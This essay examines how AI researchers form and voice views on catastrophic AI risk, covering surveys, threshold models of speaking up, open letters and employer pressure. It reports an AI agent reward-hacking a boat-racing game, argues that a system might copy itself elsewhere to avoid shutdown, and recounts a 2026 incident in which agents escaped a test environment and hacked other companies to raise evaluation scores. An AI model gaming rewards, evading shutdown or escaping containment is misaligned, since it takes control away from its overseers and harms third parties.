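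Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, published a larger test in 2025. They ran three online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total, and set their analysis plan in advance. Participants saw news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate effects on society or emphasised its benefits. Those who saw the catastrophic headlines became more concerned about catastrophe, but no less concerned about immediate harms. Participants were much more worried about immediate harms than about extinction.

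This is strong evidence against the claim that a few alarming headlines make the public forget about present harms, but weaker evidence about researchers and funders. A person can worry about two things at once, but a doctoral student who spends four years on controlling superintelligence can't spend those years on bias in hiring software. Someone would have to track grants and careers to test the objection for researchers and funders.

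In *Machines of ruthless efficiency*, the machine learning researcher Carlini describes a different harm. He finds that because arguments about extinction sound like dystopian science fiction, many reasonable colleagues also dismiss risks that don't, some of which may be only a few years away. This harm comes from association rather than competition for attention, and an experiment on the general public would not detect it.

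### Ridicule, indifference and disagreement

Three researchers at a conference lunch might all say nothing when someone mentions extinction, each for a different reason. One is worried but afraid that her colleagues will laugh. Another has never thought about it and wants to get back to her poster. The third has read Bostrom and thinks he is wrong. The person who raised the subject can't tell them apart, but only the first is hiding an opinion because of a social norm.

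Several kinds of evidence could help to tell them apart:

| Evidence | Fear of ridicule | Lack of interest | Considered disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers given anonymously | More worried than in public | Uncertain, or much the same | Much the same |
| Request to explain the argument | Can explain it | Often can't | Can explain it and name the flaw |
| A respected colleague speaks out | Becomes more willing to talk | May start to read about it | Changes little without new arguments |
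| AI systems improve sharply | Changes little unless the norm weakens | May start to pay attention | Changes if the objection was about timing |

The testimony contains signs of disagreement, lack of interest and fear of ridicule. The AAAI panel discussed the subject for months before its chairs reported that members were sceptical, which looks like considered disagreement, although their interim report didn't give the reasons. The strangers who politely changed the subject in 2016 seem mostly to have been uninterested, though they may have been hiding embarrassment. The fact that some words were considered toxic in 2022 suggests fear of ridicule, but people may also avoid a word because they think the research behind it is poor.

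A survey technique called a list experiment could measure how much fear mattered. Researchers would see four harmless statements, such as "I have reviewed for NeurIPS", and report only how many were true of them. A randomly chosen half would also see a fifth, "I am seriously worried that AI could cause human extinction." Nobody could tell which statements an individual had counted, but the difference between the two groups' averages would estimate the share who were worried. If the averages were 1.8 and 2.2, that share would be 40%. If only 25% of a similar group said they were worried when they had to sign their names, about 15% of researchers would be hiding it.

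The method needs a large sample. With 500 people in each group and a standard deviation of 1 in the number of statements each person counts, the standard error is √(1/500 + 1/500), or about 6 percentage points, so even a 15-point gap would not be overwhelming evidence. The method also couldn't distinguish researchers who are uninterested from those who disagree. Someone would have to ask them to explain the argument they reject and say what would change their minds.

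The timing of later changes is limited evidence of why researchers had avoided the subject. Language models improved dramatically at about the same time as some of the field's most respected researchers began to speak about extinction. A researcher who first raised the risk in 2023 might have been responding to the new systems or might have stopped worrying about what colleagues would think.

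## What do researchers believe, and what do they think others believe?

Researchers who keep quiet for fear of their colleagues' opinions may be wrong about what those opinions are. In *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?*, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues (2022) measured how well NLP researchers know the views of others in their field. Their NLP Community Metasurvey ran in May and June 2022, about half a year before the release of ChatGPT. Respondents said whether they agreed with each of 32 statements and guessed what share of active NLP researchers would agree. The results cover the 327 respondents who had co-authored at least two papers at ACL venues in the previous three years.

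| Statement | Agreed | Average guess |
|---|---|---|
| The field focuses too much on benchmark performance | 88% | 65% |
| The field focuses too much on scaling up models | 72% | 58% |
| Scaling up existing methods can solve practically any important problem in NLP | 17% | 47% |
| Most published NLP research is of dubious scientific value | 67% | 48% |
| Most recent research on explainable models is on the wrong track | 50% | 36% |
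| A model trained only on text could understand language in some sense | 51% | 49% |

The largest gap between what researchers believed and what they thought others believed was over scaling, which means training bigger models on more data with more computing power. Researchers who doubted that scaling would solve everything typically thought about half of their colleagues disagreed with them, but fewer than one in five did. Respondents also underestimated how many colleagues were unhappy with benchmarks and the quality of the field's science.

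Survey respondents judged opinion on AGI much better. 58% agreed that understanding AGI, with its benefits and risks, should be a significant priority for NLP researchers, and guesses about others' views were split in much the same way. Michael and colleagues conclude that NLP researchers knew they disagreed about AGI.

A smaller group, 36%, thought it plausible that decisions made by AI systems could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. Some respondents commented that they would have agreed with a milder statement. Others objected that AI systems don't make decisions, because people choose the data and the design. The statement also isn't quite about existential risk, since humanity might recover from a nuclear war.

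Respondents guessed their colleagues' views well on AGI and badly on scaling, but this doesn't necessarily mean they knew more about their colleagues' views on AGI. Respondents chose one of five ranges, such as 40–60%, and Michael and colleagues counted each range as its midpoint. Someone with no idea what her colleagues think about either topic may well choose the middle range, which counts as 50%. That guess is nearly right for AGI and badly wrong for scaling.

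Ignorance of this kind can't explain every error, though. Half of the respondents thought that research on explainable models was mostly on the wrong track, but the average guess was only 36%, so people moved away from the middle when the middle was correct. They also underestimated how many respondents thought explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary to solve some important problems in NLP, which was again 50%. Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses had the largest average error, at 20.9 percentage points.

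### Was there a silent majority?

Pluralistic ignorance occurs when many members of a group misjudge what the others believe, and it can keep a majority silent. Suppose that 60 of 100 researchers are worried about AI, but each thinks that only 30 are, and each will speak only if she believes that at least half of the others agree with her. Nobody speaks, and everyone takes the silence as evidence that few people are worried. Publishing an honest poll would be enough to end the silence, because it would show the worried researchers that most of their colleagues agree with them.

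The metasurvey gives little evidence that a silent majority was worried about catastrophe. Only a minority found a catastrophe plausible, even when they could answer without facing their colleagues. Michael and colleagues do not discuss any gap between respondents' own answers to that statement and their guesses about how others would answer. A majority did consider AGI a priority, but they already thought that about half of the field agreed, so they had no reason to feel alone. They also may not all have been worried, because someone could make AGI a priority for its benefits.

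A silent minority is still quite possible. More than a third of respondents is far more than the reactions Krueger describes would suggest. A researcher may also know that half of her colleagues share her view and still fear the other half, especially if it includes the professor who will write her reference. The metasurvey covered how many people held each opinion, but not the consequences of expressing one.

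False beliefs about colleagues better explain some behaviour around benchmarks. Michael and colleagues give the example of a young researcher who avoids a topic she considers important because she expects reviewers not to value it. If she knew that 88% of researchers in the field thought it focused too much on benchmarks, she might take the risk.

She might also be unwise to do so. Her reviewers come from the same community, and any bias they have towards high scores has persisted despite this private disapproval. Judging an unfamiliar paper without a results table takes an afternoon, far more effort than agreeing with a complaint in a survey. Respondents already guessed that most of their colleagues were critical, so learning the true figure might not change what they submit.

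The true figure is also uncertain. The 327 respondents were about 5% of those eligible, and 58% of them were in the United States, compared with 35% of ACL's members. Many heard about the survey on Twitter. If people who dislike benchmarks were more likely to take part, the guess of 65% may have been closer to the field's real opinion than the 88%.

Half of the respondents had doubts about the research on explainable models itself, which suggests that the reward system isn't the only thing holding it back. In Mosbach and colleagues' later survey, nearly everyone called interpretability important. The two results are compatible, because a researcher can want explanations and still think that most attempts to produce them are misguided. However, the earlier survey's phrase "on the wrong track" was vague, and one respondent asked whether it meant the wrong question or the wrong solution.

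### How 78% and 3% can both be true

Surveys of the wider field seem to contradict each other about how worried researchers are, but they asked different questions. Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues asked authors from two leading conferences how much priority AI safety should have (*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, 2021). AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, asked for the probability of human extinction (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, 2024). Field asked people to agree or disagree with short statements (*Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, 2025). At University College London (UCL), O’Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues let researchers answer in their own words (*What are AI researchers worried about?*, 2026).

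| Survey | Published | Respondents | Wording | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | 2021 (asked in 2019) | 524 | "How much should AI safety be prioritized relative to today?" | 68% said more |
| *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* | 2024 (asked in 2023) | 2,778 | Probability that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | Half said 5% or more |
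| Field | 2025 | 111 | "Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks" | 78% agreed |
| Field | 2025 | 111 | "Catastrophic risks from advanced AI are generally overstated" | 43% agreed |
| O’Donovan and colleagues | 2026 (asked in 2024) | 4,260, of whom 3,718 answered this question | "What one thing most worries you about AI?" | 3.4% named existential risk |

The 78% and the 3% come from different questions. People can agree that researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks without ranking those risks above others, or even thinking them likely. UCL's question let respondents choose only one greatest worry. If 78 of 100 researchers were concerned about catastrophe but 75 of them were more concerned about something else, both figures would be correct.

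Field's own results show that the 78% can include people who think catastrophic risks are overstated. The detailed table gives the figure as 77%, and 43% of the sample agreed that catastrophic risks are generally overstated. These add up to 120%, so if the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them agreed with both statements. The two views are compatible, because someone can think that newspapers exaggerate a danger and that engineers should still guard against it.

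The 3% is just as easy to misread. O'Donovan and colleagues present it as a corrective to the attention that existential risk gets in the media and in policy, but no single worry came first for many people. Malicious use was the most common, at 10.6%, and bias had 4.5%. A low share doesn't necessarily mean that researchers don't care about a harm. Only 4.0% put privacy first, but when the same researchers could tick several harms from a list, the use of people's data without consent was among their top three.

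The count also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It gave "alignment and control" (4.0%) and "disempowerment" (1.0%) their own categories, separate from existential risk. An answer could have up to three labels, so the three categories together cover between 4.0% and 8.4% of answers. Karanam, who did most of the sorting, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story". Even at 8.4%, only a small minority gave existential risk or a related worry as their main concern. More people worried about how others would use AI, and nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned malicious use, misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

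In Zhang and colleagues' survey, 68% of respondents wanted AI safety to have more priority. Zhang and colleagues defined AI safety broadly, as making systems more robust, more trustworthy and better at doing what their operators intend. Someone who wants reliable self-driving cars but has no interest in extinction could want that too. In a 2016 survey, 47% wanted more priority for AI safety, but the definition was narrower. It excluded work done mainly to improve a system's capabilities, and its examples included research on long-term existential risks. Zhang and colleagues warn that the change of definition may explain the rise.

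The 5% in AI Impacts' survey is a median, but newspapers reported it as "researchers think there's a 5 percent chance". If five researchers give probabilities of 0%, 1%, 5%, 10% and 50%, the median is 5%, though only one of them gave that answer. A median also doesn't show how many researchers are worried, because one who answers 5% may find that chance of extinction intolerable, while another may give the same answer only to avoid ruling anything out.

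AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024 and titled its report *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers: uncertain, unsafe, and sooner than we thought*, so researchers were evidently still uneasy. UCL asked its question in June and July of the same year. Both sets of answers are more than two years old, a long time in this field, so neither is good evidence of what researchers think in late 2026.

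### Objections to the questions

AI Impacts invited about 20,000 researchers to take its 2023 survey, including Thomas Dietterich, a former president of AAAI, who read the questions and declined. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he thought many of the questions took "the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some required respondents to assume that someone would eventually build machines able to outperform people at every task, which not every researcher accepts. Dietterich said that almost any answer to such a question could support an alarming conclusion. He wanted a careful analysis of each risk instead, and doubted that most respondents were doing one when they gave a number.

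Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, did take part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it asked about human extinction without saying how it would happen. O'Donovan and colleagues add that asking for probabilities treats researchers as if they had special knowledge of the future, and hides how uncertain they are and how much their concerns vary.

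Critics also pointed to AI Impacts' funding, some of which came from organisations linked to effective altruism. Grace replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against AI causing extinction, and that her colleagues' beliefs were more varied than people assumed. She thought at least one survey should find out whether most researchers considered existential risk a concern, though she didn't claim it was the only subject worth asking about.

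Dietterich is right that a conditional question can mislead. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that anyone will ever build such machines, and a 10% chance that they would cause extinction if someone did. Her overall estimate of extinction by this route is 5%, but she would answer 10% to a survey question that assumes the machines exist. This is a problem mainly when journalists leave out the condition. Grace's reply is also reasonable, because nobody can find out what researchers think about extinction without asking them, and a respondent who considers the idea absurd can answer 0%.

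Asking about extinction may still make people take it more seriously than they otherwise would. UCL's open question avoids this problem but misses any worry that respondents don't think of first. Questions that mention extinction are best seen as measuring how likely researchers think a disaster is, and open questions as measuring what is on their minds.

Using the same wording at least lets readers follow changes over time. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) reports that almost all its questions were identical to those of 2016 and 2022. If the framing pushed answers up by a similar amount each time, and similar people replied, a change between surveys could still be informative.

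### Who replies

Most of the people invited to these surveys did not answer. Zhang and colleagues got replies from 17% of the researchers they contacted, AI Impacts from about 14% and Field from about 10%. O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, but this counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed answers from 4,260 of the 99,516 people they invited, or 4.3%.

A low response rate biases a survey only if the people who reply differ from those who don't. This could happen if worry about extinction affects who replies. Suppose AI Impacts invited 20,000 researchers, of whom 4,000 were very worried about extinction. If 25% of the very worried and 11% of the others replied, the survey would have 2,760 respondents, close to the real number, and 36% of them would be very worried, compared with 20% of those invited.

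Dietterich's refusal shows that the topic can drive sceptics away, but worried researchers may be too busy to reply, which could bias the results in the opposite direction. Margaret Mitchell, then chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her invitation because she generally doesn't answer emails from strangers who ask her to do more work. She suspected that junior people were more likely to respond. She also complained that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI and ethics, whose authors might have had other priorities.

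AI Impacts responded to earlier criticism by inviting more people from more conferences. In the published version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace's team reports that most groups responded at similar rates. This makes bias less likely on traits that surveyors can look up for people who never replied, such as where they work. It doesn't show whether worried people were more likely to reply, because nobody knows how worried the people who didn't reply were.

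Zhang and colleagues also compared the two groups and saw no "concerning levels of response bias", but their respondents had published less influential work on average and were more likely to be academics, which fits Mitchell's guess. Most of the safety researchers in Field's small sample came from an AI safety fellowship that he also belonged to, but they were only about 9% of respondents, so they can't account for the 78%. Academics, who made up two thirds of the sample, gave the statement an average of 3.95 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly above the overall 3.92.

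### The reasons researchers give

Unlike percentages, interviews can show why people hold an opinion. In February and March 2022, Vael Gates (2022), then a postdoctoral researcher at Stanford, interviewed 86 researchers who had recently had papers accepted at NeurIPS or ICML. The invitation didn't mention the dangers of advanced AI, so that topic couldn't affect who agreed to take part.

Gates asked when AGI would arrive and then presented two arguments. The first was that highly intelligent systems will not do exactly what their designers intended, which is dangerous. Gates illustrated this with a program trained to play a boat-racing game. Its designers rewarded it for points, expecting it to win races, but it learned to circle in one corner of the course and collect the points that kept reappearing there. Many of the researchers Gates questioned accepted this argument, partly because they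 knew of similar problems in existing systems.

Fewer accepted the second argument, that such a system would have an incentive to avoid being shut down. Some said people could always stop it physically. Others expected people to supervise it or other AI systems to monitor it, and some thought designers would stop using the kinds of reward that cause the problem. Gates replied that a system as intelligent as a person might anticipate being stopped and copy itself elsewhere.

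Some researchers questioned whether AGI would come at all. They said that progress was too slow, that AGI would take something other than deep learning, or that a machine would need a body. Some thought human creativity or biology was special, and some thought scientists would have to understand the brain first. Others accepted that AGI was possible but thought it was too early to work on its dangers. Gates sympathised with this view if AGI was 300 years away, but not if it might be 10 to 40 years away. Another group thought misuse by people was a bigger problem, or that humanity faced worse threats. Russia invaded Ukraine while the interviews were under way, and several researchers brought up nuclear war.

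These answers look more like disagreement and lack of attention than hidden fear. Most of the researchers had never thought about what AI would be like in 50 years. About 76% had heard of AI safety, but only 39% had heard of AI alignment. Many were probably working out their objections during the conversation. Gates often argued back, and some may have been too polite to say how weak they found the case. Most interviewees were senior doctoral students, so professors may have had better-developed reasons.

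The UCL survey also found that 5% of researchers who considered AGI inevitable named existential risk or alignment as their greatest worry, compared with 1% of those who didn't. O'Donovan and colleagues didn't define AGI, so the two groups may have had different things in mind. But researchers can sincerely disagree about the danger because they disagree about whether AGI will arrive.

Field thinks much of the scepticism comes from not knowing the arguments. He asked respondents how well they knew "instrumental convergence", the theory of self-preservation that Häggström summarises. In his sample, 63% had never heard of the term or knew only the name, while 21% knew it at least fairly well. Respondents who knew it better were less likely to call catastrophic risks overstated.

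The correlation was only −0.23, however, so familiarity accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers (0.23² ≈ 0.05). The direction of causation is also unclear, because people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Researchers may also know an idea without knowing its name. About half of the sample agreed that sufficiently advanced systems would develop drives towards self-preservation and control, which is most of the theory.

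In a small experiment, Field also gave each respondent one of four short readings at random, including a warning by Stuart Russell and an ordinary news article that didn't mention AGI, and asked for their opinions before and after. Opinions barely changed, whichever reading people got. If unfamiliarity were the main cause of scepticism, a clear statement of the argument should have had some effect. But only 87 people continued past the readings, about 22 for each, so the experiment could have missed a moderate change. Reading a short excerpt is also a weak substitute for knowing a subject.

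## Who speaks up about safety, and at what cost?

A researcher who thinks AI could be catastrophic has to decide whether to say so in public. Her decision depends partly on her colleagues, because the first person to raise an awkward subject usually gets more ridicule than the fiftieth. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, Granovetter (1978) modelled such choices. His main example was a riot, but he meant the model to cover any yes-or-no choice whose risks depend on how many others make it, such as joining a strike or walking out of a boring lecture.

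### Granovetter's model

Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must act before she does. If 100 researchers are all somewhat worried about AI and each has a different threshold from 0 to 99, the one with threshold 0 speaks whatever the others do. The one with threshold 1 then joins her, those two are enough for the one with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 have spoken.

If a researcher whose threshold is 2 replaces the one whose threshold is 1, the first researcher still speaks, but nobody is willing to be second. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51. A visitor would probably think the first group was full of activists and the second had one crank and 99 sceptics, although the groups differ by a single person. Granovetter warns that it is risky to infer people's opinions from what their group does.

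In general, let *F*(*x*) be the share of people whose threshold is *x* or lower, and let *r*(*t*) be the share who have spoken by step *t*. Then:

*r*(*t* + 1) = *F*(*r*(*t*))

The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*, because everyone whose threshold has been met is already speaking. If thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25 and a standard deviation of 12, about two people speak unprompted and the process stops at about four speakers. If the standard deviation is 13, about three speak unprompted and nearly everyone follows.

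People are less rigid than this. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) replaced the fixed threshold with a probability of speaking, 1 / (1 + e^(*m*(*T* − *L*))), where *T* is a person's threshold and *L* is the percentage already speaking. With *m* = 0.2, someone with a threshold of 2 has a 45% chance of speaking at each step when only one person in 100 has spoken, and may later fall silent again. In their simulations, this small amount of randomness meant that removing one person changed the outcome much less, so Granovetter's example probably exaggerates how fragile such a process is.

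The simple model also counts everyone equally, but in machine learning one famous professor attracts more notice than dozens of students. If the lone speaker in the second group counted as ten people, everyone with a threshold of ten or lower would follow her, and there would then be enough speakers for everyone else to join.

In *Sparks and prairie fires* (1989), the economist Timur Kuran used similar reasoning to explain why revolutions surprise people. He argued that people who come to dislike their government hide their dislike while the opposition looks weak. The government therefore looks secure until a minor event makes the opposition seem a little larger, and then support for the government may collapse. Kuran calls this concealment "preference falsification", and it goes further than keeping quiet. A worried researcher who says nothing at lunch is censoring herself, but if she joins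 in the jokes about killer robots, she misleads her colleagues about what she thinks.

Kuran adds that such a change looks inevitable afterwards. It also gives people who had been content a reason to claim they had always had doubts. This calls for some caution about what researchers now say they privately believed before 2023.

Applying either theory to AI researchers requires guessing, because the main surveys measured opinions. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey gave probabilities, and those in the NLP metasurvey also guessed their colleagues' views. Two people with identical answers could still have thresholds of 0 and 99. Granovetter suggests inferring thresholds afterwards from the order in which people acted. One early test used the dates when women in 23 Korean villages first adopted family planning. Its predictions were good only when the women's characteristics explained more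 than half of the variation in their thresholds, and some of those characteristics may have been recorded too late to count as predictors. Open letters could provide similar data if their organisers released the time of each signature, though people who sign before publication usually can't see who else has signed.

### What changed in 2023

In early 2023 a reporter asked at a White House briefing whether it was crazy to worry that "literally everyone on Earth will die". Krueger recalled soon afterwards that the press secretary couldn't suppress her laughter. After ten years in the field, he thought researchers dismissed the risk mainly for cultural and historical reasons.

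OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training more powerful systems. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell backed it, but Elon Musk was the only AI company leader to do so, according to the short guide *What open letters have been written about AI safety?*

Geoffrey Hinton, whose student Alex Krizhevsky had built AlexNet, announced on 1 May that he had left Google. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without having to consider how that would affect Google, which he thought had acted responsibly. He had previously thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away or more, but he no longer believed this.

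Part of Bengio's explanation was that ChatGPT and GPT-4 had convinced him that human-level AI could be much closer than he had thought. But he had known the arguments for years, and he said in interviews that researchers find it hard to accept that work they are proud of might endanger people. He thought he hadn't wanted to look at the question too closely. A leading researcher was now attributing to himself a motive that Hendrycks and Woodside had suggested a year earlier.

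On 30 May the Center for AI Safety published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

These people may have been responding to new evidence, to each other, or to both. Granovetter discusses a similar problem with people who open their umbrellas at the start of a shower. They may seem to be copying each other when they are all reacting to the rain. But some people wait until enough others have opened theirs, and the rain lowers the number they wait for. Similarly, GPT-4 could have lowered the number of people many researchers needed to see speak up before doing so themselves, while Hinton's announcement pushed the number of speakers past that threshold.

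New evidence better explains why Hinton and Bengio themselves spoke up. Bengio signed the pause letter more than a month before Hinton left Google, so Hinton's departure can't have made him feel free to speak. Neither had much to fear from colleagues, since they had shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, and Hinton was 75. Admitting that they had misjudged the consequences of their own work was also unlikely to make them look good.

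For everyone else, permission to speak probably mattered more than new evidence. If new evidence had simply made researchers more afraid, their anonymous survey answers should have changed too. AI Impacts asked researchers in 2016, mid-2022 and late 2023 about the chance of extremely bad outcomes, such as human extinction, and the median answer was 5% each time. Between the last two surveys, ChatGPT and GPT-4 appeared and public warnings multiplied. Researchers did react to the new systems, since their median forecast for when machines would outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. This is only moderate evidence, because a median can hide changes among the most worried people and the respondents were not all the same people each time.

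Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, saw the same models and heard the same colleagues but remained publicly sceptical. A researcher could therefore have both the evidence and the freedom to voice concern and still disagree.

### What different people stand to lose

Granovetter expected teachers without tenure to have higher thresholds for striking than teachers with it, and the same logic applies to speaking up. A doctoral student needs references from the people she might annoy, and if a hiring committee rejects her, she will rarely learn whether her opinions were a reason. As a master's student, Krueger argued with his supervisor in front of the whole research group, and he still became a professor. But people who left the field after a similar argument seldom publish their recollections, so we can't tell from his case how common his good fortune was.

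A tenured professor who speaks up about safety is hard to fire, but she can still lose grants, invitations and the respect of colleagues. Before 2023 she might have lost prospective students as well. The subject once made many professors look strange, but it now seems to help them recruit. Naomi Saphra told Transformer that safety is now a "super, super hot topic" and that academia "is not hurting for students".

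Company employees often know the most about the newest systems and have the most money at stake. In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI had asked departing staff to sign agreements never to criticise the company or reveal that these terms existed, and that those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that spring, refused to sign although he expected this to cost him most of his family's wealth. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI then released most former employees from the terms.

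A threat like this can keep employees quiet even if the company never carries it out, because anyone deciding whether to speak has to consider what the company could do. The secrecy also made it hard for an employee to find out whether her colleagues had kept quiet because they were content or afraid.

The following month, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024). They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks they worried about were not yet regulated. An employee who reported a dangerous but lawful plan might have no protection. They asked companies to give up agreements that forbid criticism about risks, to stop punishing such criticism through employees' earned shares, and to set up an anonymous way to report concerns to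 the board, regulators and an independent organisation. The Hill reported that six of the 13 withheld their names. According to Engadget, OpenAI replied that it agreed "rigorous debate is crucial", which did not commit it to the signers' principles.

Companies can also limit what their current researchers publish. Transformer reports that OpenAI and DeepMind tightened their rules from around 2022, as they began to sell products. A former OpenAI employee, who asked for anonymity because he feared retaliation, described an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who searched papers and blog posts for anything unflattering. He said most comments from outside the research team were about appearances, not the quality of the work. A former OpenAI researcher also said the bar was much lower for claims about how good AI would be than for claims about its downsides.

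The former employee said that staff avoid projects they don't expect the review to clear, much as academics abandon methods that fail to beat the state of the art. His is one anonymous account of one company, and nobody can count the studies that were never started. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembers being fairly well insulated from commercial pressure, though he suspects this would be harder now.

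A chief executive who says that AI could be catastrophic can sound responsible and make the company's product seem powerful. Transformer argues that companies use broad warnings in this way, then reassure the public that they are the right people to build the technology. An employee who describes a particular failure in the product is much less welcome. Executives' public statements are therefore weak evidence of how freely their staff can speak.

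### More than a thousand signatures

On 21 July 2026, OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two other companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Sam Altman called it the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". He later said in a podcast that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development".

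A week after the disclosure, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to control the pace of automated AI development, but they didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* lists Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, among the signers, and Fortune (2026) adds the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. By early August, the software developer Simon Willison had reported 1,324 signatures.

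The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026) saved a copy of the list as *Pacing the Frontier*. Of the 1,134 signers, 533 worked at Anthropic, 330 at OpenAI, 191 at Google and 62 at Meta. In total, 267 (24%) withheld their names, compared with 46% of the signers in 2024. Speaking up had probably become safer, but the two groups also took very different risks. The 2024 signers criticised their employers' treatment of staff, while OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the 2026 statement, so Anthropic employees who signed it were agreeing with their chief executive.

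In a threshold model, anonymous signatures add to the total that everyone else sees, so a person who would never speak under her own name can still help others reach their thresholds. They do less to persuade someone who is waiting for a particular person, such as her manager, to sign.

Some employees went further under their own names. Swante Scholz of Google wrote, "I worry my company is contributing to AI race dynamics", and he thought those dynamics made a catastrophe much more likely. Others signed without being very alarmed. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet, and Danny Sawyer of Google warned that a badly planned slowdown could do more harm than good. Signing is evidence that someone wants the option of slowing down, but not that they expect extinction.

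The letter's wording helps explain this range. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, praised it for leaving out the full extent of the danger, because this let people sign without endorsing any particular view of it. Nate Soares, who leads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, complained that the letter played down a risk that many experts consider enormous. Both may be right, since a milder text attracts more signers but reveals less about what each signer believes.

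The major statements since 2023 suggest that signers respond to the action proposed as well as to how alarming the text is. They include a 2025 call to ban superintelligence, again from the Future of Life Institute, which more than 50,000 people have signed, according to AI Safety Newsletter.

| Statement | Who signed | What they asked for |
|---|---|---|
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Some leading researchers, but only one head of an AI company | A halt of at least six months |
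| Statement on AI Risk, May 2023 | Leading researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic | Priority for reducing the risk of extinction |
| Right to Warn, June 2024 | 13 current and former employees | Freedom to criticise and report risks |
| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | More than 50,000 people, including members of the public | A ban until scientists agree it is safe and the public supports it |
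| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 | More than 1,100 company employees at launch | Tools for slowing down later |

In 2023, company leaders signed a sentence about extinction that imposed no restrictions on them, but almost none had signed the request for a pause two months earlier. By then, they were apparently less reluctant to endorse a statement containing the word "extinction" than a demand that would require their companies to give something up.

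Several people who signed the statement in 2026 saw signing as a way to change what others believed about the field. John Schulman, chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said that the statement helped establish "common knowledge". Jeff Klingner of Google wrote that coordination becomes possible once everyone in the companies, and in both China and the United States, sees that all the others also want to slow down.

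Common knowledge is enough only if companies have thresholds. A company that would slow down if all its rivals did is like the last researcher in Granovetter's example, and learning that the others are ready could be enough for it to act. But Axios describes the companies' situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each one gains by racing ahead even if all the others slow down. In that case no number of signatures would be enough, and someone would have to check on the companies and penalise cheating. The request for technical and governance tools makes most sense if Axios is right.

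OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement cautiously. OpenAI said that the world may at some point need to pace AI development, and that it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government. Anthropic pointed to its own research on AI systems that improve themselves. Neither endorsement included a promise to slow down, so the companies gave up little by supporting the statement. Mowshowitz noted that xAI, now part of SpaceX, was conspicuously missing. A rival that stays out could undermine any agreement among the others.

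Kokotajlo risked most of his family's wealth in 2024 by refusing OpenAI's exit terms. Taking that risk is good evidence that his warnings about the dangers of AI were sincere, but it doesn't show that he is right.

The July statement is hard to interpret for the same reason as the events of 2023. People who signed it may have been reacting to each other, to the frightening security breach disclosed a week earlier, or to both. Nobody can separate the two influences without knowing when each person signed.

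### When doubt is the costly opinion

The statement had 1,134 signatories, but most of their colleagues did not sign it. On the day it appeared, the researcher Andrew Trask divided the number of signatures from each company by the company's number of employees on LinkedIn. He got 9.8% for Anthropic, 3.3% for OpenAI and 1.9% for Google DeepMind, according to Mowshowitz. These shares are rough, because the employee counts include people in sales and administration, and many staff may not have heard of the statement in time. Still, about nine in ten Anthropic employees had not signed a text that their chief executive supported, so not signing can't have been conspicuous.

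The pressure is probably stronger in organisations that exist to prevent a catastrophe. Transformer reports that the funder Coefficient Giving has put more than $205 million since January 2024 into groups working on the transition to very powerful AI. Many safety researchers in the San Francisco area have close friends, colleagues and partners in the same organisations or at the leading companies. A researcher there who comes to think the risk is tiny may have to find a new employer and defend her view to the people she lives with. The AI Alignment Forum admits people only after existing members trust their work, and a job in the field is not enough. This keeps the quality of discussion high but could also discourage newcomers from challenging the members' assumptions.

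Soares (2025) argues in *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* that people who work on AI policy routinely understate their fears. He describes a dinner with an elected official at which the boldest worry his companions would mention was that AI might help Iran produce nuclear material. The official replied that he was more worried about superintelligence wiping everyone out, possibly starting within three years. Soares also says that some members of Congress praised his forthcoming book in private but none would endorse it publicly.

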